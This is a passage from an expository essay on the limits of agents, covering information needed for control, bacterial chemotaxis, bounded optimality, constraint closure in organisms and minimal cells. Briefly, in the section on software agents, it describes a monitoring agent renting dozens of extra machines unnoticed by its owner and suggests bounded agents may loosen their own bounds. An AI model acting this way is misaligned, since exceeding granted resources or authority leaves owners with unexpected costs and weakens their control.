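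The theorem covers a single step of control. For a longer series of steps, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the corresponding result "very weak". Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) address ongoing control in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*. To hold a noisy system steady, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped.

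For a bit that flips by itself at a rate γ, and that the controller wants to keep at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, the minimum information rate is

(2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

in natural units, which one divides by ln 2 to get bits. If the bit flips once a second on average, holding it at 0 for 90% of the time takes at least 2.5 bits a second. For 99% the figure is 6.5 and for 99.9% it is 9.9. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, so no agent with a finite flow of information can keep such a bit perfectly still.

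The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong state. With a target of 90%, it does this about once for every nine seconds the bit is correct. Leighton and colleagues show that this takes less information than acting only on errors, because a controller that never flips a correct bit needs more precise information about when the bit is correct.

### How much a bacterium needs to know

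The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves toward higher concentrations of food by alternating roughly straight "runs" with "tumbles" that turn it at random. It compares concentrations along its path and delays the next tumble when the concentration is rising. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) derives the maximum speed at which such a swimmer can climb a gradient, given the rate at which it receives information. This maximum grows with the square root of the information rate, so doubling it takes four times as much information.

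They then measured both quantities. They tracked swimming cells to find out the changes in concentration a cell meets. They also held 442 cells still in a small chamber, raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, and used a fluorescent signal to follow the response of an enzyme inside each cell. They calculated from the response and its noise that information flows at around 0.01 bits a second in a gradient that rises by about a fifth per millimetre.

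That is far less than the roughly one bit per run a cell would need to be sure whether it is going up or down the gradient. The cell is about as well informed as a yes-or-no sensor that is right 56% of the time, which supplies about a hundredth of a bit per reading. It still makes progress because a slight bias adds up over many runs. In real gradients, the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

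The flow of information is small mainly because the cell's own signalling chemistry is noisy. Food molecules also reach the cell at random, so even a perfect sensor would give an imprecise reading. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this physical limit, but Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* that the cells fall far short of it. In very shallow gradients, the cells captured at most about 1.4% of the information available in the arriving molecules. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient the researchers considered, mainly because a strong signal makes even a poor sensor fairly good, while an ideal sensor gains little more.

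Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why the cell falls short of the limit. It has to work across a wide range of concentrations and detect many substances with one cluster of receptors. A better sensor might also use more energy than the extra food would provide. They propose looking for individual cells or mutants that come closer to the limit, since finding them would show that better sensing is possible and that most cells evolved to sense less well than they could.

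The shortfall may matter little to the bacterium. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reviews simulations in which a cell that used every arriving molecule drifted only a few times faster. Endres adds that noise may help cells explore patchy surroundings, and that more detailed simulations of the chemistry should test the result. The 66% figure compares *E. coli* only with the best possible swimmer that runs and tumbles. When Leighton and colleagues allow any kind of steering, they find that running and tumbling does markedly worse than the optimum, although the optimum requires a sense of direction that bacteria lack.

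An estimate based only on the laws of diffusion would overstate how much information *E. coli* gets by a factor of ten to a hundred. The cell has a tighter limit, which a different cell might not have.

### Do limits make an agent harmless?

Even if every agent is bounded, an artificial agent might still become very dangerous. People are bounded too, and some have been extremely dangerous. A limit is reassuring only if it lies below the level at which an agent can do serious harm, and the physical limits are far above human performance.

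If each calculation erases 64 bits at Landauer's minimum energy, 20 watts could power roughly 10^20 calculations a second, which is 10,000 times the 10^16 that *Scenarios and branch points* assumes for the brain. Reversible hardware could exceed this rate, and a machine could use more than 20 watts. Signals in a computer also travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, while nerve impulses reach about 100 metres a second.

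An agent can win without approaching an ideal. A chess program on a laptop is subject to every limit in this section and cannot search the whole game, but it beats the best human players because it searches better than they do.

A more serious argument from limits concerns practical bottlenecks rather than physics. An AI chip that uses millions of times the minimum energy will run into problems with heat, wiring and cost long before it reaches Landauer's bound. *Scenarios and branch points* itself concludes that conventional digital computers would need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance. Past rates of improvement may not continue. Processor efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but the doubling has slowed since then. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* calculated in 2016 that, at the earlier rate, processors would reach the bound within 18 to 59 years,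 depending on how many bits they discard.

An agent can also lack information even when it has enough computation. A drug trial takes months, however fast the researchers think. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. In the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), which Touchette and Lloyd discuss, an error in x doubles on average at every step when r = 4. Someone who measures x a thousand times more precisely can forecast it for only about ten more steps. This is an obstacle to any agent whose plan depends on long forecasts.

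Chaos limits control much less than it limits prediction, provided the agent can keep observing the system and correcting it. By the same theorem, a controller of this map needs only about one bit of new information per step to keep x in a small region, if it can adjust the system accurately enough.

The argument from bottlenecks is better because it concerns obstacles that actually stop systems, but each obstacle has to be measured and may not last. Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at power, chips, data and communication delays in 2024 and estimated that they would still allow a training run by 2030 about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. That estimate might be too high or too low, but evidence of this kind is more relevant than Landauer's bound to judging how capable AI systems could soon become.

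### Good enough and as good as possible

Limits also change what it means to act rationally. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that real decision makers have too little information, time and computing power to find the best option. In his account they "satisfice", which means they look for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above £300,000. She doesn't need to know every offer she could receive, and if no acceptable offer arrives for months, she can lower her standard.

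Some economists replied that satisficing is just optimisation with the cost of searching included. If waiting for another offer costs £2,000 and would raise the price by £1,500 on average, the seller should stop. But she has to estimate those numbers, which also takes time, and she might then ask how long to spend estimating them. An agent that tried to optimise every decision about how to decide would never finish.

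Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in 1995 by asking about the program rather than about each decision. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment:

l_opt = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(Agent(l, M), E, U).

M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs that can run on it. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running program l on M, including any delays. E is the environment, U measures how good each course of events is, and V is the expected value of U. The program does not have to prove that it is the best or even evaluate whether it is.

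One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. Say a letter arrives every 100 milliseconds. One program reads 80% of postcodes correctly in 30 milliseconds, another reads 95% in 90, and a third reads 99% but needs 300, so it misses the deadline. The 95% program is the best. On a computer four times as fast, the 99% program needs only 75 milliseconds and becomes the best.

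Only finitely many programs fit into a finite memory, so every such machine has a best program for a given environment. Its limits therefore don't rule out an agent that is as good as the hardware allows. Finding the best program may be far harder than the task itself, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, for all sufficiently hard problems, it does at least as well on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine. Both standards are relative to an environment, so a program that is ideal for sorting British mail may be useless in Japan.

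### How long to think

Psychologists have applied similar ideas to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and others developed from about 2015, researchers look for the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time and mental effort it takes. They describe the problem a person faces and the strategies the mind could plausibly use, work out which strategy is best by this measure, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, the researchers revise their assumptions and try again.

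*One and Done?* by Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) shows how such an analysis can favour very little thought. Suppose a walker comes to a fork and, given everything she has seen, the left path is correct with probability 0.7. She can't read this number off directly, but she can imagine how things might turn out. Each of these mental samples favours the left path with probability 0.7 and otherwise the right, and she takes the path that most samples favour. Taking a path takes 1 unit of time and each sample takes 0.1. A correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0.

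Without sampling she guesses and is right half the time, so she earns 0.50 per unit of time. With one sample, she goes left with probability 0.7 and is then right with probability 0.7. She goes right with probability 0.3 and is then right with probability 0.3. Her chance of being correct is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

and 0.58/1.1 is 0.53. Three samples favour the left path by majority with probability 0.784, which raises her chance of being correct to 0.61, but she now needs 1.3 units of time and earns only 0.47.

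| Samples | Chance of a correct choice | Reward per unit of time if a sample costs 0.1 | Reward per unit of time if a sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

A single sample is best at the higher penalty per sample. If the penalty is a tenth as large, seven samples are best, but the reward rises only from 0.53 to 0.61. Even unlimited sampling with no penalty could not raise it above 0.70, because the walker's evidence leaves a 30% chance that the left path is wrong. To do better, she would need more evidence, such as a map.

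The best strategy in the example also depends on the assumed cost of a sample. If that cost were above 0.16, guessing would be better than thinking. Critics of resource-rational analysis have pointed out that a researcher who can freely choose the costs and the available strategies can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The approach is more convincing when researchers measure the cost independently or use it to predict behaviour in a new task.

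### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the full state of the world or store the best action for every situation, so it has to use approximations.

The rules of chess fit on a page, but the game has more than 10^44 legal positions. A 20-watt computer that erased one bit per position, using the minimum energy Landauer's principle allows, would need over 10^15 years to go through them. The real world is larger than chess, and it contains other agents who may be as complicated as the one trying to predict them.

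Javed and Sutton conclude that a small agent may do better if it never stops learning, even in a world whose rules never change. A delivery driver who can remember only one district's streets should learn the district she is in and forget the last one, whereas a driver with a perfect memory could learn the whole city once and stop. Faster computers may not close the gap between an agent's capacity and the world's complexity, because they also bring better sensors, which deliver more data, and make the other agents in the world more complex.

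This claim remains an empirical hypothesis about which problems matter. Noughts and crosses is a small world for any modern computer, and a designer can sometimes make a large problem small by restricting the task. Ashby's law also requires the agent to distinguish only the conditions that call for different responses, so a driver needs to know whether the road is icy but not where every ice crystal is.

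Some proposals from 2026 build limits into the definition of a software agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts an agent with an operating system process, which is a running program. A process executes instructions that somebody wrote beforehand, whereas an agent pursues a goal and decides how to reach it as it goes. Foster defines an agent by a goal G, a policy generator Π that decides what to do, a persistent memory M, and an interface E with the environment. A language model that only answers one prompt is not an agent by this definition, because it has no lasting memory or goal.

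Foster sees managing its own limits as part of what an agent does. An operating system may stop a process that exceeds a memory limit, but an agent with a budget should anticipate the cost, consider what the goal is worth, and switch to a cheaper method or ask for more before the money runs out. For example, an agent that monitors a cloud service might respond to a fault by renting dozens of extra machines, and its owner might not notice until the bill arrives. Foster wants systems that predict such spending and intervene before it happens.

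The *Artificial Agency Program* describes a resource-limited agent that is rewarded for improving its predictions and penalized for the resources it uses. One of its hypotheses is that an agent that shifts its budget between observing, acting and thinking as the task demands will outperform one with the same total budget and a fixed schedule. Another is that an agent will spend resources on better sensors and more powerful means of action as long as the gains outweigh the resources spent. Neither has been confirmed yet, but the second suggests that a bounded agent may have good reason to loosen its own bounds.

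Foster sometimes lists authority alongside information, time and resources as a limit on an agent, but he leaves it out of the four components. He argues that authority belongs to the relationship between an agent and whoever it acts for. An agent may have the password, time and computing power to delete a database but lack permission to do so, and a larger or smaller budget would not change that.

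## How constraints make an organism an agent

Petrol burning in an open dish only heats the air. In an engine's cylinder, the same petrol can move a car because the walls block nearly all of the hot gas's possible movements, so it pushes the piston as it expands. Some theoretical biologists think constraints enable organisms to act in much the same way, except that an organism has to build and repair its own constraints. If they are right, an agent that lost all its constraints might still release energy but could not use it to act.

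### Systems that produce themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-production, for what they saw as the mark of a living thing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn keep the network going and set it apart as a unit in space. A cell, for example, produces the molecules that carry out its chemistry and those that form its boundary. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because the cars it produces don't build or maintain the factory.

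Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation in 1974. Particles move on a grid, and a catalyst fuses pairs of them into "links", which can join into a chain. If the chain closes around the catalyst, raw material can still get in, but the catalyst and the loose links can't get out. Links decay at random, and a loose link can fill a gap in the chain. When Varela and Barry McMullin rebuilt the program in the 1990s, the chain failed to repair itself because the loose links bonded to each other and got stuck. The original program turned out to contain a constraint, missing from the published description, that made repair possible by preventing loose links near the chain from bonding too early.

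Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that autopoiesis leaves unclear what is circular about a living thing. Many lifeless processes are also circular. For example, water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and flows back. And a cell is not closed in any simple sense, since matter and energy constantly pass through it.

Around 2000, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman took up the chemist Peter Atkins's idea that work is a constrained release of energy, as when a cylinder directs expanding gas against a piston. He added that building the cylinder also takes work. For a car engine, people did that work beforehand in a factory. In a cell, constraints channel energy into work, and part of that work builds more constraints. Kauffman called this a work–constraint cycle.

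### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio turn this cycle into a set of definitions. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction or the flow of oxygen through the body, that alters, uses up or produces something. Suppose that A becomes B in some process. Then C is a constraint on the process, at a timescale τ, if

1. C makes a difference to how A becomes B, and
2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same over the time τ.

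The timescale is roughly how long the process takes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. It binds briefly to other molecules during the reaction and falls apart after some hours or days, but neither change matters at the reaction's timescale. Blood vessels likewise keep their shape while oxygen travels from the lungs to the cells, although the body may grow new vessels over a longer period.

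Montévil and Mossio's sense of "constraint" is narrower than "anything that excludes states or actions." A small supply of fuel limits what an engine can do, but it isn't a constraint in their sense, because the engine uses it up.

One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces or repairs what the first needs to work. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes, which assemble proteins.

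A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on another member and has at least one other member that depends on it. "Directly" means that no further production step comes in between. The set must also not be divisible into two sets that each have closure, since it would then describe two systems.

The simplest example is a cell with a three-step cycle. Enzymes turn small molecules into lipids, the fatty molecules that make up the membrane. The lipids rebuild the membrane, which holds the enzymes together.

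The enzymes meet both conditions for a constraint on lipid production, because the reaction would be far too slow without them and it leaves them intact. The lipids are only a product until they become part of the membrane. The membrane constrains the drift of molecules, because the cell's contents would scatter without it and it keeps its structure when molecules bump into it. The membrane depends on the enzymes because they constrain the lipid production that renews it.

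It is less obvious that the enzymes depend on the membrane, which doesn't make any enzymes. It does maintain one feature that they need, their concentration in a small space. But enzymes also break down, and no membrane can replace them. A more convincing loop therefore includes the ribosomes:

| Constraint | What it does | How long it must hold steady | What maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Speeds up the production of lipids | One reaction, often less than a second | Ribosomes build new enzymes |
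| Ribosome | Assembles amino acids into proteins | One protein, about 20 seconds in a bacterium | Other ribosomes make its proteins, and the membrane keeps the raw materials close |
| Membrane | Keeps the cell's contents together | Minutes to hours | Enzymes make new lipids |

A real cell has thousands of other parts, and Montévil and Mossio concede that nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism.

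The loop has to connect fast processes with slow ones. A single lipid reaction is over almost at once, but many of them together maintain the membrane, which changes much more slowly. Enzymes rely on ribosomes, which work more slowly than they do. Any closed loop needs both steps from fast to slow and steps from slow to fast, because it has to return to the timescale where it started.

A cell with closure still depends on its surroundings. It needs food, gives off heat, and may rely on constraints that it does nothing to maintain. A flowerpot, for example, constrains a plant by holding the soil around its roots, but the pot isn't part of the closed set because the plant doesn't repair it. The water cycle lacks closure because clouds and rain turn into one another instead of guiding one another's production, and the sun and the ground, which shape the cycle, don't depend on it.

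### How a limit can enable

An enzyme speeds up a reaction that could happen without it but might take centuries. Montévil and Mossio conclude that, over unlimited time, most biological constraints only limit a process. Over the seconds or years that matter to an organism, the same constraints bring about results that would otherwise almost never occur.

Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, illustrate this with a model of evolution that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987. Each individual has 20 genetic settings, and only the combination with every setting at 1 brings any benefit. There are 2^20, or about a million, combinations, so blind search is very unlikely to find the right one. But some settings can be left open, and an individual can try random values for them 1,000 times during its life.

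Suppose ten settings are fixed at 1 and ten are open. Only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations remain, and 1,000 random tries find the right one about 62% of the time. Individuals that find it sooner have more offspring, and after about 100 generations no setting in the population is fixed at 0. An individual with even one setting fixed at 0 could never find the right combination. Fixing settings therefore helps only if it excludes wrong combinations and keeps the right one.

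Wilson and Prescott also built a version in which a slow process and a fast one constrain each other, and it soon settles on the right combination. They present it as a model of closure, but neither process produces the other, and nothing in the model would decay if one stopped. The model is therefore better evidence that constraints can be enabling than that organisms must produce their own constraints.

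### Is an unconstrained agent impossible?

These ideas suggest an argument:

1. An agent is distinct from its surroundings.
2. The distinction lasts only if something maintains it.
3. Maintaining it takes constraints that channel energy.
4. Therefore no agent is free of constraints.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since an agent that senses and acts on its surroundings can't be identical with them. The border between the two may be vague. For example, people can disagree about whether a web is part of the spider, but they can still distinguish the spider from a fly.

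The second premise is weaker. AIXI is separate from its environment only because Hutter's formula defines them as separate, and a formula needs no upkeep. Some physical things don't need it either. A stone can stay distinct from the beach around it for thousands of years, and a steel robot could stay in one piece long after its battery died.

Defenders of closure can reply that a stone is a separate object but not a self. On their view, a self has to maintain itself, because otherwise nothing could be good or bad for it. A bacterium ceases to exist if its membrane bursts, so the damage is bad for the bacterium itself, whereas a robot's breakdown is bad for its owner.

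The trouble with this reply is that other people can maintain an agent. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine and nurses to clean her blood, and she is no less an agent for it. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced more of her body with durable parts that technicians serviced. If she still noticed what went on around her, made plans and carried them out, it would be odd to say that she had stopped being an agent because somebody else did the repairs. Self-maintenance may well explain how the earliest agents arose and why they have interests of their own, but it doesn't follow that every agent must maintain itself.

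The third premise also needs to change, because the strong bonds in a stone or a steel casing hold it together without channelling any energy. But the conclusion doesn't depend on maintenance. To act, an agent needs constraints that direct energy towards some outcomes rather than others, as the engine needs its cylinder. To sense, it needs a structure that responds differently to different conditions and lasts long enough to do so. This argument applies to bacteria, dialysis patients and robots alike, whoever repairs them.

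Every physical agent is under some constraint, but it doesn't follow that any particular constraint has to stay. Bacteria change the lipids in their membranes when the temperature drops, and a surgeon can replace a heart valve with a metal one. In both cases, a replacement does the old part's job. Closure lets us identify the constraints an organism can't lose without a replacement, by removing one and checking whether the others decay. A mouse's cage isn't one of them, because the mouse's organs keep working as before when somebody opens the door.

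Candle flames are a difficult case for the theory of closure. A flame keeps itself burning by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it and by drawing in fresh oxygen as its hot gases rise. However, it burns the wick that guides the wax rather than rebuilding it. The flame does sustain its own pattern of rising gas, but that is a single pattern, and closure requires several constraints with different roles. A river that cuts its own channel falls short for the same reason. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, regard it as controversial whether such systems have a simpler form of self-determination.

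The philosopher Justin Garson raises the example of a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak helps keep itself going, but it has no parts that rebuild one another, so it lacks closure as Montévil and Mossio define it.

Mossio and Bich accept that ecosystems might have closure. In a forest, for example, the trees hold the soil in place, and the soil organisms release nutrients that the trees need. But a forest doesn't obviously sense its surroundings and act on them as a whole, even though the animals in it do. So closure probably isn't enough to make something an agent. If a durable robot can be an agent, closure isn't necessary either.

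### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a different account of what makes something a separate thing. It uses the Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities. A blanket is a set of states that separates a system's internal states from the external ones. In a bacterium it might consist of the receptors that detect food and the motors that move the cell. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

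p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Food molecules in the water affect the bacterium's internal chemistry only through what happens at its surface.

Friston's free energy principle adds that a system that persists tends to stay in the states typical of it. Friston summarizes this as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". The surprise of a state, called its surprisal, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the system being in that state. A state that a system is in half of the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a state that it is in one time out of 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. For a fish, being on dry land has a very high surprisal.

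An organism can't calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston therefore uses a quantity that is never smaller than the surprisal, the free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D.

Here, s is what the organism senses, and D measures how far its implicit estimate of the outside world is from the best possible one. The organism can reduce D by perceiving more accurately. It can also act so that what it senses becomes more typical, as a person does by putting on a coat when she is cold.

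On this account too, nothing can be a separate thing without a constraint, because the blanket excludes direct influence between inside and outside. But the account applies to far more than agents, including a stone, whose surface separates its interior from the air. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) similarly objects that the free energy principle treats pendulums and people alike. A pushed pendulum is briefly in an unlikely position and then swings back to its usual one, so if avoiding unlikely states were enough for having goals, a pendulum would have them.

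Supporters of the principle can answer that people, unlike pendulums, predict and plan. Nave's main example is therefore a machine that also predicts, the control centre of Britain's National Grid, near Reading. It keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and calling on reserves, such as water stored on a Welsh mountain. The centre also depends on its own success, because in a blackout it would run on backup generators for a while and then shut down.

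Nave argues that the control centre still differs from a bacterium. The centre's copper wires and silicon chips survive a blackout, and it can carry on as before when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane fall apart without the activity they make possible, so the cell needs that activity to exist. Nave therefore prefers closure of constraints, and concludes that only systems with this closure have their own existence as a goal.

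The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds. Wires slowly corrode and chips slowly wear out, and a human embryo can develop normally after years in liquid nitrogen with its metabolism stopped. Freezing also stops the decay, so Nave could restrict her claim to cells at temperatures where their chemistry runs. A more important question is whether an agent must have its own existence as a goal. The control centre senses its surroundings and acts to bring about a particular voltage, which makes it an agent in the wide sense. Nave's criticism is a good reason to distinguish organisms from such machines, but the machines also need constraints.

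### Goals that self-maintenance doesn't explain

Closure is supposed to explain both how organisms stay alive and why they have purposes. The heart's purpose is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain a body that maintains the heart. The whole organism's purpose is to go on existing. Cuciniello (2026) argues in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* that this explanation works for an organism whose organisation is stable. When someone loses a kidney, for example, the other one grows and takes over its work, which keeps the rest of the body going as before.

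The philosopher Thomas Teufel has objected even to this modest version. If an organism maintains itself, it must be both the cause and the effect of its own activity. But its parts change all the time, and on the usual mechanistic view a whole with different parts is a different whole. The body that carries out a repair would then be a different thing from the body that results, and the first would cause the second in the ordinary way. Cuciniello answers that the relations between the constraints stay the same. A cell replaces its enzymes, but it still has enzymes that renew the membrane and ribosomes that renew the enzymes.

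James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne raise a related worry, that only particular parts of an organism, never "the whole organism", control what happens in it. Closure is compatible with this, because saying that an enzyme depends on the whole cell just means that it depends on the ribosomes, the membrane and the other constraints.

Development is harder to explain, because the relations between the constraints change as well. A tadpole breaks down its gills and tail while it grows lungs and legs. If its goal is to maintain its present organisation, it seems to be working against that goal. Tiago Rama argues that a tadpole's current needs can't explain why it turns into a frog. Laura Nuño de la Rosa points out that an early vertebrate embryo doesn't yet maintain itself as an integrated whole, so self-maintenance is a result of development and can hardly explain it.

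Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings reply that a tadpole is not an unfinished frog, because the animal maintains itself at every stage. They describe development as a change in the animal's functions that its own regulatory systems direct. They think the fertilised egg first reproduces into many cells, and development begins only when these cells form one integrated organism. DiFrisco and Matteo Mossio add that an animal can remain the same individual without keeping any particular structure or function, as long as an unbroken causal process links each organisation to the next.

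This account reasonably explains why the frog is the same animal as the tadpole, but not why becoming a frog should count as a success for the tadpole if its only goal was to maintain itself. The appeal to regulation also leaves open why the regulatory systems favour one change over another. Defenders of closure sometimes answer that these systems evolved, but then, as Cuciniello notes, the goals seem to come from natural selection rather than from the organism. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that organisms help shape their own evolution, so that some goals belong to a whole lineage.

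The criticism undermines the step from "this agent has to maintain itself" to "this agent's goal is to maintain itself". Pacific salmon, for example, must constantly maintain their bodies as they swim upriver, but they die after spawning, so the journey plainly doesn't achieve survival. The cell example still holds, because a cell needs its membrane whether or not it has a purpose.

### Three sources of constraint on possible agents

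AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed a broader scheme in which self-maintenance is only one part. They ask why, of all possible agents, some kinds are common and others don't exist. They tentatively suggest that three things constrain which agents appear: being a thing, natural selection and reason.

To be a thing, an agent has to remain recognisable over time. One explanation of this uses Markov blankets. On this account, isolation would protect the agent, but it needs contact with the world for food and information.

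Natural selection then favours some agents over others, but it can work only on what already exists. It requires a population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect their survival and reproduction. This explains why bacteria and humans share most of their genetic code. Both inherited it from a common ancestor, and changes to such basic machinery are usually harmful.

Agents are also subject to constraints of reason, which don't depend on their history. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers. After three swaps she has the fruit she started with and is three pennies poorer. An agent can violate this constraint and still exist, but doing so makes some agents likely to do badly, and selection may then remove them.

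The researchers cite work on bacterial size as a model for the theory they hope for. Ribosomes take up a larger share of the volume in larger bacteria. If the trend continued, a bacterium with the volume of a cube 10 micrometres across would consist entirely of ribosomes. One with the volume of a cube 0.1 micrometres across would be all DNA. These limits apply to bacteria of the usual design, but some bacteria fall outside them because their design differs. The largest fill about 98% of their volume with storage compartments, which need few proteins, and the smallest have fewer genes and thinner envelopes.

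The scheme is an untested proposal, and the researchers say that it may turn out to be misguided. They also restrict the order of the three sources to agents that arise from lifeless matter. In that case, stable things have to exist before selection can act on them, and selection has to produce capable minds before reason can guide them. A designer, by contrast, could build a machine that reasons without any ancestors that competed to survive, although its parts would still have to hold together while it works.

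## What organisms need from their surroundings

A cell that builds and repairs its own membrane still takes its raw materials and energy from outside. Species vary widely in how much else they need. We can therefore test the claim that every organism depends on its surroundings by finding the most independent organism and seeing what it still needs.

### Prey, light and chemical energy

Heterotrophs, such as humans, get their carbon from organic matter made by other organisms, while autotrophs, such as oak trees, make their own organic matter from carbon dioxide. *Why are archaea not pathogenic?* singles out organisms that also get their energy and electrons from organic matter. Cells use electrons to build molecules, and they release energy by passing electrons to other substances, such as oxygen in humans. A person gets carbon, energy and electrons from a slice of bread, whereas an oak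 gets carbon from the air, energy from light and electrons from water. Some microbes fall in between. *Methanosphaera*, which often lives in animals, can consume organic substances but takes its electrons from hydrogen gas.

The oak's overall reaction is

6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O + light → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂.

Making 180 grams of glucose this way takes about 2,870 kilojoules, and a caterpillar that eats the glucose can get no more than that back. An autotroph makes its own food but still needs energy from outside, either from light or, in some microbes, from chemicals such as hydrogen. Not depending on prey can be an advantage. Foxes may starve if the rabbits disappear, while grass doesn't need rabbits, although both would die if the sky stayed dark.

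Autotrophs can still depend on other organisms for things besides carbon. Plants need nitrogen for their proteins but can't use the nitrogen gas in the air, so outside fertilised fields they rely mostly on microbes that convert it into a usable form. A more independent organism would also convert nitrogen for itself.

### A bacterium nearly alone in a gold mine

In 2008 Dylan Chivian and colleagues described such an organism, a bacterium they provisionally named *Candidatus* Desulforudis audaxviator. They had sequenced DNA in water from a rock fracture 2.8 kilometres down in the Mponeng gold mine in South Africa. More than 99% of the DNA fragments came from this one kind of bacterium, according to *Microbial ecology of the deep terrestrial subsurface*, and the researchers attributed the rest to contamination from drilling or the laboratory.

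Its genome contains all the genes needed to turn inorganic carbon into organic matter, fix nitrogen gas, and make every amino acid. Chivian and colleagues also found genes for swimming and forming spores. The bacterium can switch to living as a heterotroph when organic food is available.

It still needs a source of energy, and in the mine that comes from the rock. Uranium, thorium and a radioactive form of potassium give off radiation that splits water molecules. This produces hydrogen, along with reactive compounds that turn sulphide minerals into sulphate. The bacterium then combines the two products:

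4 H₂ + SO₄²⁻ + H⁺ → HS⁻ + 4 H₂O

Under standard conditions, this releases about 150 kilojoules for every four moles of hydrogen. Reacting the same hydrogen with oxygen would release about six times as much, but there is practically no oxygen at that depth.

Microbes in such places live extremely slowly. *Single cell genomics indicates horizontal gene transfer and viral infections* gives generation times of hundreds to thousands of years for deep underground communities. In 2019 Olga Karnachuk and colleagues reported that a strain from a deep well in Siberia doubled in about 28 hours in the laboratory, so the slow growth seems to be due to the poor supply of energy rather than the bacterium itself. The result also shows that the bacterium needs hydrogen or some other fuel, whether it comes from radioactive decay, as in the mine, or from a gas bottle.

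The claim that the bacterium lives alone also needs some qualification. A water sample can't show what lives attached to the rock, and the work on single cells found signs of viral infection and of genes from other microbes in a deep underground population of the same phylum. Elsewhere, the bacterium lives among other microbes. *Candidatus Desulforudis audaxviator dominates a 975 m deep groundwater community* reconstructed 26 genomes from one such community in Sweden. But if the reading of the Mponeng genome is right, the bacterium could live without any other organism, provided it had water, minerals, dissolved gases and a source of chemical energy.

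It might not even need to be near the Sun. *Microbial habitability of Europa sustained by radioactive sources* models a similar energy supply beneath the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, and calculates that it would be enough for bacteria of this kind under certain conditions. This supply could last a very long time, because uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, about the present age of the Sun. No one knows whether anything lives on Europa.

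### Cells that get nearly everything from outside

The opposite extreme is JCVI-syn3.0, a deliberately simplified cell that Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues presented in 2016. It descends from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes disease in goats. The team tested which genes the cell could lose without dying or growing much more slowly, and built a genome from those it needed. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* counts 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA molecules, a total of 473.

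Mycoplasmas are parasites that have lost the ability to make many essential substances, and the minimal cell imports these too. It copies its DNA, builds proteins and gets energy from sugar, but it needs a supply of amino acids, fats, vitamins and the building blocks of DNA. *Evolution of a minimal cell* reports growing a nearly identical strain at a steady 37 °C in SP4, a rich laboratory broth, with a substitute for animal serum. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* gives the minimal cell's doubling time as two to three hours, compared with one hour for its parent, which has the full genome.

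*Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* points out that the set of necessary genes changes with the growth medium, so the count of 473 depends partly on the broth used. For instance, a cell can grow in a broth that lacks some amino acid only if it has the genes to make that amino acid. In 2016, the precise function of 149 of the 473 genes was unknown, and by 2026 the function of about 15% of the cell's proteins was still unknown.

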